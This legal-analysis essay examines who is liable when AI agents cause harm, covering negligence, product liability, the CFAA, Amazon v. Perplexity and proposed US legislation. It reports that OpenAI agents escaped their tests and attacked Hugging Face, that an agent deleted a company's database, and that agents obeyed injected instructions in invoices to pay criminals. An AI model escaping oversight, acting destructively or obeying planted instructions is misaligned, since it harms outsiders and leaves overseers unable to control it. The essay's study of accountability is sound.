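Most fraud victims lose only money, and US courts often reject negligence claims for pure economic loss. After a gas well near Los Angeles leaked for months from October 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for income they lost when residents moved away. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected their claim because they had suffered no injury or property damage.

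One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread much further than physical ones. A fire damages the buildings it reaches, but a closed road can cost every business in a city some trade, and judges see no obvious place to limit liability. Another reason is that people can often protect themselves in advance through contracts or insurance. This second reason is weak for the holiday-home customers, who could hardly have negotiated with a model developer they had never heard of. The first applies to them better, since one faulty update could lead to hundreds of thousands of claims, though a critic could reply that this is a reason to make the developer more careful.

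English law is similar. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal ruined in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but nothing for the batches it couldn't start during the power cut. On the same reasoning, a firm whose computers an agent physically damaged could claim for repairs, but the car-rental firms that lost their bookings at PocketOS would struggle to recover their losses. Whether deleted data counts as damaged property is unsettled.

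There are exceptions, but they rarely make the developer liable. Fraud is one, but it requires that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. A business can also be liable for careless statements to people who rely on them, as Air Canada was. The A&O Shearman article reports that the lawyers on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce think a chatbot's statements are unlikely to be treated as the developer's, and that they would instead hold responsible the company that provided the chatbot to customers. The holiday-home customers therefore have a reasonable claim against the travel company but a weak one against the developer.

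California courts make an exception for some claims where the defendant's work was meant to affect the claimant in particular. This exception might cover a developer that built an agent for one charity's donors, but probably not one that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses.

### The UK statement on autonomy and misuse

For the Taskforce's July 2026 statement, Lavy and colleagues considered when a developer or deployer is responsible for what happens after it has given up control of the system. They concluded that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer, or both, would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). They also concluded that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a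 bad actor's misuse, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse.

The rule on misuse comes from the ordinary law of intervening acts. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains it with a comparison taken from the statement. A knife manufacturer presumably knows that some buyers will stab people, but it doesn't usually have to pay, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation between the sale and the wound.

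An autonomous agent also makes something like a decision, so a developer might argue that the agent broke the chain of causation in the same way. Unlike a knife attacker, though, software can't be sued, so if the agent's choice ended everyone else's responsibility, there might be nobody left to hold liable. Lavy and colleagues expect a court to consider what the system could do, how independently it worked, and how closely anyone supervised it or should have.

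The labels "accident" and "misuse" therefore have legal consequences. A developer has a strong argument that it did not cause the loss if a fraudster ordered the agent to take a stranger's money, but a weak one if the agent took the money unprompted.

The first conclusion gives victims only limited help. Freshfields and other law firms treat it as a point about causation, so a claimant would presumably still have to prove a duty and a breach, and get past the rule restricting claims for pure economic loss. Lavy and colleagues also think that without fault or a contract, whoever suffers a loss usually has to bear it. The phrase "developer and/or deployer" also leaves open which of them pays. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker expects that the developer of a narrow application will often be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually won't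 be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Whittaker advised on the statement, so he is a good guide to its meaning but not an independent judge of it.

A deployer owes duties to its customers, but the model's developer may have refused, in its contract with the deployer, to cover the cost of harm. A&O Shearman calls such businesses the "squeezed middle". Where no contract prevents it, a business that has paid a victim can ask an English court to make the developer contribute. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the example of a hospital trust whose diagnostic tool harms a patient. The trust can't escape liability by blaming the tool's developer, but it can claim some of the money back from the developer.

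Courts don't have to follow the statement, but it could still be influential because the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs the Taskforce, and courts have often cited its 2019 statement on cryptoassets. Law Gazette reports that the Taskforce warned of possible "liability gaps" where claimants can't prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

### The weak point in the knife comparison

A&O Shearman doubts that a knife is a good comparison, because misuse of a powerful AI model could do far more widespread damage. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also watch for signs of fraud and close an account, whereas a knife manufacturer can't see how its knives are used after they are sold. The exception for companies with the power to prevent misuse could therefore apply to AI developers much more often than to knife manufacturers. It would apply less to a developer that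 publishes its model for anyone to download, because it gives up that power on release.

Lavy and colleagues also think it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it releases a system without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm misuse could do, but they expect such cases to be rare. English judges have shown some openness to the idea. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), a shipbroker sold an old ship that was likely to end up in Bangladesh's dangerous scrapyards, and a worker there fell to his death. The Court of Appeal held that his widow had an arguable case against the shipbroker. The ruling only allowed the claim to continue, and the danger was far more specific than the possibility that someone will use a language model to commit fraud.

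The developer will usually not have to pay in the case of the criminal order. The victims' best chance is to show that the developer knew of a particular jailbreak, or of this customer's frauds, and did nothing.

### Which rule covers the hijacked agent?

A criminal planted the instruction in the invoice, so the theft looks like misuse. But he never operated the agent, which was working on its user's task without anyone directing each step, so the theft also fits the description of an autonomous act.

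The two rules start from opposite presumptions. The developer probably doesn't have to pay under the misuse rule, but probably does under the rule on autonomous acts, since developers can hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable when they publish how often it succeeds.

*Stansbie v Troman* (1948) is a closer comparison than the knife, because the criminal in this case used a tool that was in someone else's hands. A decorator working alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief took jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it. The thief's decision didn't break the chain of causation, because keeping thieves out was the reason for locking the door. American courts apply a similar principle when the risk of a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A model sold for handling mail from strangers should be able to resist instructions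 in that mail, so a developer that neglected this resembles the decorator.

The comparison is imperfect because the decorator had a contract with the householder and could have locked the door in a second, whereas no developer knows how to stop every injection attack. A court should probably ask whether the developer took reasonable precautions against an attack it knew was coming. The exception to the misuse rule involves much the same question, which is whether the company should have prevented the misuse. Both rules would then favour a developer that trained its model to resist injection, tested it against attackers who adapt and published the results. They would give little protection to a developer that sold a model for paying bills after seeing most attacks succeed.

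The deployer may be easier to hold liable, because it will struggle to justify omitting a precaution as cheap as a list of approved payees.

If the user sues, a court may reduce his damages for contributory negligence, meaning his own carelessness. Lavy and colleagues mention users who ignore warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a court is less likely to reduce a private person's damages than a business's.

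### When the user wasn't watching

A developer can also argue that the real cause of the harm was the user's failure to supervise the agent. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that when human and machine contributions are hard to separate, the law can create "moral crumple zones". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced this term for people who take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber in 2018, prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the car's safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

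The best reason not to let the user's inattention break the chain of causation is that it is predictable, since companies sell agents on the promise that nobody has to watch them. Some harms, like the PocketOS deletion, also happen too fast for anyone to step in. Mukherjee and Chang cite Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who caution that adding a human to an automated process doesn't guarantee accountability. If a click on "approve" protected developers from liability, they would have a reason to add approval boxes that they know people will click without reading.

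Under American tort law, a third person's failure to prevent a harm doesn't usually release whoever carelessly created the danger. A court can still make a careless user pay part of the damages, which preserves his reason to supervise the agent. The developer has a much stronger argument against liability if the user saw the agent taking strangers' money and let it continue, because the user then chose to allow the harm rather than carelessly failing to prevent it.

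### Product liability in the United States

Courts examine the developer's conduct in a negligence claim and the product it sold in a product liability claim. American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked brake disc, and is of little use here because every copy of a model is the same. The other two, defective design and inadequate warnings, are more promising grounds for a claim.

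In many states, a product has a **design defect** if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided foreseeable harm. A bill-paying agent, for example, could be designed to ask the user before paying any new account. The seller would answer that this makes the agent slower and more annoying, and a jury would weigh that inconvenience against the thefts prevented. California also lets a claimant argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That argument could help a user who never imagined that his agent might follow instructions written in an invoice.

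A **failure-to-warn** claim concerns a danger the seller should have disclosed. A clear warning about prompt injection might persuade some users to set a spending limit, but it doesn't help a stranger who never sees it. Warnings also don't excuse a seller from adopting a reasonable safer design.

It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a product. The American Law Institute's definition centres on "tangible personal property", as Mukherjee and Chang note, and courts have been unwilling to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom hunters who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia could not bring a product liability claim against its publisher. More recently, courts have distinguished the design of software from the ideas it conveys. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died bring product liability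 claims against Character.AI, but only over defects in the app itself. This distinction should help people harmed by agents, because an unwanted bank transfer is an action rather than an idea.

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on ten counts, including strict liability and negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case may lead to another ruling on developer liability, but it concerns a chatbot's effects on public safety, so it won't directly settle liability for agents that move money.

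Even a favourable ruling would not help most fraud victims, because American product liability generally compensates financial loss only when it follows from injury to a person or damage to other property. It would cover the loss of a house that burned down because an agent mismanaged the heating system, but probably not the loss of money from a bank account that an agent emptied.

### The EU's revised directive

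The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider the product's cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after sale.

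The company that makes the finished agent is liable as its manufacturer. If the model inside is defective, the model's developer can also be liable as the maker of a component, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. Neither can avoid this liability through its terms of service. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

Several rules help claimants who would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a complicated system. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Where technical complexity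 makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive also differs from the UK statement on harm that a criminal helps cause. Under the directive, a company's liability is not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage, and the recitals mention someone who exploits a security weakness. Suppose a criminal hides text in an email that makes a family's agent erase their photographs. If the agent was defective because it obeyed such text, the family can recover the full cost of restoration from the agent's maker.

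But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used professionally. PocketOS could not have claimed compensation. A user whose agent paid €500 to a criminal could not claim either, because the recitals expressly exclude pure economic loss.

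The table compares strict product liability in the three legal systems.

| | United States | UK | EU, new directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is stand-alone software a product? | Courts differ | Probably not | Yes |
| Can a business claim for damage to its own property? | Often | Not for business property | No |
| Does it cover erased personal data? | Unsettled | Probably not | Yes |
| Does it cover money sent to a criminal? | Generally no | No | No |

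The UK entries may change because the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether to extend strict product liability to software.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims that product liability doesn't cover, by making it easier to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of fraud therefore depend on national rules, which vary a good deal. For example, French law has no general bar on claims for pure economic loss, while German law usually requires harm to a protected interest such as health or property.

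### The legal response to the Hugging Face attack

Product liability is a poor fit for OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face because the company had not yet sold the main model involved. There was also no outside criminal to blame. Under the UK statement, the attack would be an autonomous act by agents whose developer was also their user. Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world* predicts that English judges would reject "the AI did it" as an answer and would ask about foreseeability, testing and oversight.

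In the United States, the states responded first. A coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the attack. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the letter as a demand for transparency and accountability. Park, on the news site Forkast, describes it as a demand that OpenAI preserve evidence, made by Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird. Such a letter isn't a lawsuit, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving it risks penalties if a suit follows. Alabama also subpoenaed OpenAI.

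California opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena at the end of September. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

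California is suing OpenAI on two claims. The first is public nuisance, an old legal action against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. The second, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled users and the public about how safely it tested its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, an order to end the harm, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation.

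These claims avoid some obstacles that a private victim would face. The state doesn't have to show that it suffered injury or property damage, so the rule on pure economic loss is much less of a problem. It can also ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which matters more here than compensation. But courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making former sellers of lead paint pay to remove it from homes, because they had promoted it knowing the danger. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to an opioid manufacturer. California will have to persuade a court that a risk to computers in general interferes with a public right, even though the known intrusions affected particular organisations.

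The size of any fine depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million users who saw a misleading statement about safety, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Fines go to public funds, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its costs.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions, and that it had cooperated with the attorney general's office.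 Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

If a private victim sued OpenAI in negligence, taking the same precautions as other laboratories would be some evidence of reasonable care. But if every laboratory has identified the challenge, OpenAI could foresee it too. Following industry practice is also not a complete defense, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owner of two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm argued that few tugs carried radios to receive weather warnings. Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that some precautions are so important that a company must take them even if nobody else in its industry does.

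## Can anyone be guilty of a crime that no human intended?

California can win its civil suit over the Hugging Face attack without proving that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. A prosecutor would have a harder task, because fraud and hacking charges usually require proof of a particularly clear guilty state of mind.

### What a person has to intend or know

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have partly adopted, distinguishes four guilty states of mind. The table applies them to the user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and whose agent then defrauds strangers.

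| State of mind | Meaning | The user |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Wanting the result | Hopes the agent will cheat people |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | Doesn't want anyone cheated but is sure it will happen |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Thinks the agent may well cheat and lets it run |
| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have | Never thinks about it, though he should have |

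Criminal negligence also has to be a gross departure from reasonable care, so it is harder to prove than negligence in a civil claim.

Fraud and hacking usually require intention or knowledge because the same act can be innocent. A trader may quote a customer the wrong price because he misread a price list or because he is lying. US federal wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a statement that he knows is or might be untrue, in order to gain by it or cause a loss. The words "might be" bring the offence closer to recklessness, but a user who has no idea what his agent is telling people still lacks the necessary knowledge.

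A few crimes do not require intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a food warehouse. Prosecutors only had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. A person can therefore be guilty of a crime that no human intended, but that crime will rarely be fraud or hacking.

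### The gap in the hacking law

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information. Recklessly causing damage is also an offence, but only if the intruder accessed the computer intentionally. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires the intruder to know that the access is unauthorized.

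In the plain version of the gym case, the man asked for a class and learned only afterwards how the agent had got it. Even if the agent's trick was unauthorised access, he didn't know about it when it happened, and finding out later doesn't make him guilty of it. If he then tells the agent to carry on, he may be guilty of whatever it does next.

Fraud law has the same gap when the user's instruction was careless. The pyramid scheme's victims received false promises, but perhaps no human behind the scheme knew of them. The user's position changes once he finds out. In England, for example, keeping money that he knows he received through someone's mistake and has a legal duty to return can be theft.

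### Amazon v. Perplexity

A court applying the CFAA has to decide who accessed the computer before it asks what anyone intended. The first federal appeals court to consider that question for an AI agent did so in a civil case. The Act also lets companies sue over intrusions that cost them at least $5,000 in a year.

The case concerned Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose optional Assistant can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

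On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. According to an account on Mondaq, she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which an appeals court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though account holders had agreed. Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had likewise acted without authorization. On this view, a customer can't give a shopping agent permission on the site's behalf.

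The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, suspended the injunction and then threw it out on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so someone else had to be accessing the computer.

To decide who had accessed Amazon's computers, the judges looked at how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, only the user's own browser contacted Amazon, so the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Amazon's claim under California's hacking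 law failed for the same reason.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an AI browser.

The ruling is narrow. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court didn't address whether Perplexity had acted without authorization, so the judges neither accepted nor rejected Chesney's view that the customer's permission wasn't enough. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does.

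On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. The case is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. Evidence that those servers had contacted Amazon directly would undermine the fact on which the ruling depended.

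Amazon now relies more on contract law. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. In September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, and telling shoppers in a message that unauthorized agents break the conditions the shoppers have agreed to.

The ruling protects Perplexity by treating its customers as the people who accessed the store, which could expose those customers to claims instead. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as better law than the order it replaced. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users. The judges' concern for ordinary shoppers suggests that courts would resist such claims, at least where the user only shopped.

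The result could differ if the agent runs on a company's own servers and contacts websites from there. Ropes & Gray warns developers that a court might then treat the company as the one gaining access. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI launched the agents itself and had no outside user, so it is the obvious candidate for "whoever". A prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers.

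### The debate over intent

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incidents. He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession.

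Imagining employees in place of the agents shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the guilty mind that is missing from the real case. An employee who wrote that an attack was unethical and joined it anyway would have a guilty mind, and OpenAI could be guilty through him. The agents wrote much the same thing, but the law doesn't treat their text as a person's state of mind. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm told senators the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws. He pointed to the FTC and state tort law as other ways to hold companies accountable.

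Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed. He argued that only the company responsible for the first such incident could say it didn't know an agent might do this, so later intrusions are at least knowing.

Whether Kajunju is right depends on what the company has to know. Suppose one test run in 10,000 ends with an agent breaking into an outside computer, and a company launches 100,000 independent runs. It should expect about ten intrusions, and the chance of at least one is

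1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

The company is practically certain that some agent will break in somewhere. But a prosecutor has to charge a particular intrusion, and the company may not have known that Hugging Face would be the target. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can also be nearly certain that a worker will die, yet we wouldn't say that it knowingly killed him. Kajunju's argument supports a charge of recklessness better than one that requires knowledge. The argument would be much stronger against a company that repeated the same test, with the same security flaw, after agents had already used that flaw to escape.

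Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warns that an agent might do something for which prosecutors would charge a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning is convincing for crimes that require intent but too broad for civil claims.

### Four ways around the gap

One option is to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He had noticed the compartment but said he didn't know what was in it. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction, reasoning that a person who avoids the truth to have an excuse is as guilty as one who knows it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court said the defendant must believe it highly probable that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning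 it.

The willful blindness rule could catch some users who give careless instructions. If a man told a friend that his agent was surely cheating people and then switched off its activity reports, a jury could find that he knew about the cheating. But a vague instruction isn't enough, even though Köbis and colleagues found that vague goals make cheating easier, because a user who never thought about fraud hasn't deliberately avoided learning of it. The rule is also a poor fit for a developer that tests its agents thoroughly and publishes the results, although it might apply to one that cancelled a test because it expected to find crimes.

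Prosecutors could instead rely on recklessness, which is easier to prove because the defendant only has to be aware of a serious risk. If an agent controlling a heating system killed someone, a user who had ignored repeated warnings might be guilty of manslaughter. Recklessness is less useful to prosecutors for the harms that agents have caused so far. Under the CFAA, the damage can be reckless, but the access must still be intentional. England has a general offence of recklessly damaging property, but altering a computer's contents doesn't count unless it impairs the machine's physical condition. Deleting a company's database, as the agent did at PocketOS, would normally fall outside that offence.

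A company can also be guilty of its employees' crimes. Under US federal law, this happens when an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Since September 2025, a large organisation in the UK can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud by an employee or another person acting for it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. Both rules require a person to have committed a crime. If no employee meant to break into Hugging Face, there is no employee's crime to attribute to OpenAI, and an agent that the law treats as a tool can't stand in for the employee.

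American prosecutors sometimes try to combine what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals and held that the jury could add together its employees' knowledge. At an AI company, one team might know that agents tend to escape from tests and another that a particular test has a route to the internet, so that together they would know how great the danger was. But knowing about a danger isn't the same as intending to break in, and several courts have refused to find fraudulent intent by combining different people's states of mind.

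The last route is **innocent agency**, the doctrine that someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is guilty of it. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a five-year-old child gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the child meant any harm.

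The doctrine of innocent agency would cover someone who ordered a fraud if the AI agent hired unsuspecting freelancers to help with it. A court hardly needs the doctrine for the AI agent's own acts, because a person who commits a crime with a tool, as a burglar does with a crowbar, is guilty of that crime. The criminal who plants an instruction in an invoice is guilty for the same reason. But innocent agency attributes one person's act to another who already has a guilty mind, so it can't create one for the gym member or for a user who never suspected a pyramid scheme.

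### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want Congress to change the CFAA. They had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by 1 October, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) summarises three main provisions of the act.

- Operators, meaning those who run an agent, would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that it would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
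- Developers would face both kinds of liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of it.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers.

The bill's effect depends on what state of mind it requires of the operator. Before the hearing, Hawley spoke of making users liable for "reckless deployment", according to Roll Call. If recklessness is enough, the bill would cover a user who suspected that his agent might hack something and let it run. If he has to know that it will, the bill adds much less to present law. The gym member who suspected nothing would not be covered under either standard.

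The standard for developers is a bigger change. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a company could commit a serious crime even if no one there was aware of the danger. In practice, the developer of any leading model knows that it can hack, because developers test for this ability and publish the results. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. There is no settled standard for what is reasonable, and leaving that question to a jury is harsher when the penalty may be prison than when it is damages. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail if their products cause harm.

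Security firms might also object, since they use agents that can break into computers to test their clients' defences. Their clients agree to the tests, but the developer of such an agent knows what it can do, and a customer could use it against someone who hasn't agreed. Developers that publish models for anyone to download have a similar problem, because users can remove the safeguards.

Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because lawmakers are supposed to write such statutes without singling out a technology. Congress could meet this objection with an amendment that covers anyone who recklessly launches software that breaks into computers, whether or not the software uses AI.

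Other opposition is political. At the hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead of China, and President Trump has also urged restraint on regulation. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed to a growing understanding that voluntary commitments aren't enough. Democrats at the hearing concentrated on mandatory safety standards and reviews, which could prevent an attack rather than punish someone afterward.

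The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not make it easier to convict a user whose agent ran a pyramid scheme through ordinary emails and bank transfers.

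## Should developers be liable even when they were careful?

Under the bill from Hawley and Murphy, a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, yet its agents would still do some harm. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) starts from the premise that AI systems, like people, make imperfect decisions, so wider use inevitably brings some harm. When nobody was careless, the victim usually bears the loss under negligence law, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

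### Ten million payments

Suppose agents handle 10 million payments a year for small businesses. One in 20,000 wrongly takes $2,000 from an outsider, who can't get it back from whoever received it. These 500 errors cost outsiders $1 million a year. The developer could spend $600,000 a year on a filter that prevents 80% of the errors. Users could catch half of the rest by comparing charges with their own records, at a cost of $60,000 in time. Assume this check catches only errors the filter misses, such as a charge to a customer who cancelled by phone.

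| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Filter | $600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Filter and users' check | $660,000 | $100,000 | $760,000 |

Leaving out the filter is careless under Learned Hand's test, because the filter costs $600,000 and prevents $800,000 in losses. A developer facing negligence claims therefore buys the filter and owes nothing for the remaining $200,000 in losses. A developer facing strict liability also buys it, because paying the extra claims would cost more. The number of errors is the same under both rules, but only strict liability makes the developer bear that $200,000, which comes to 2 cents a payment.

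Strict liability doesn't make a developer buy every possible precaution. If the filter cost $900,000, the developer would rather pay the $800,000 in claims.

Liability for the 2 cents of expected loss that remains despite the filter can still affect how many payments agents make. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell showed that liability rules can affect how often people do something risky, because courts judge how carefully they did it but seldom whether they should have done it so often. Suppose the filter is the developer's only expense, so it charges 6 cents a payment under negligence and 8 cents under strict liability. A business that values an agent's help at 7 cents will use it under negligence, although the full cost, including the expected loss to outsiders, is 8 cents. Under strict liability, it will make the payment by hand. The effect is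 slight for a payment agent but larger for more dangerous agents. If an agent that hires people and collects money left $5 of expected harm per task after every sensible precaution, strict liability would add that $5 to the price and give users a good reason to consider whether they needed the agent.

Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing a loss on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. For most of these errors that is the developer, since one filter covers every user. But only the user knows about the customer who cancelled by phone, and users have no reason to check their records if the developer pays for every loss. A court could give them a reason by making careless users reimburse the developer, or the developer could offer a discount to users who check. Checking costs users 0.6 cents a payment and saves a strictly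 liable developer 1 cent, so a discount of 0.8 cents would leave both better off.

All of this assumes that courts compensate lost money. Under the rule on pure economic loss they often don't, and then the developer may have no legal reason to buy even the filter. In this example, allowing negligence claims for stolen money would prevent $800,000 of losses, while moving to strict liability would mainly change who bears the remaining $200,000. For victims of fraud, whether the law covers lost money may matter more than whether they have to prove carelessness.

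### The case for negligence

American courts will probably keep asking whether the developer was careful. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says they are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security.

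Calo's forecast fits how judges have limited strict liability before. They apply it to blasting because explosives can injure bystanders however carefully the crew works. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway car leaked a toxic chemical in a yard near Chicago, and the yard's owner wanted the shipper to pay for the clean-up regardless of fault. Judge Richard Posner refused because careful handling would have prevented the leak and negligence law already gave people a reason to be careful. A developer could make the same argument about the 400 errors a year that the filter stops, but not about the 100 it misses.

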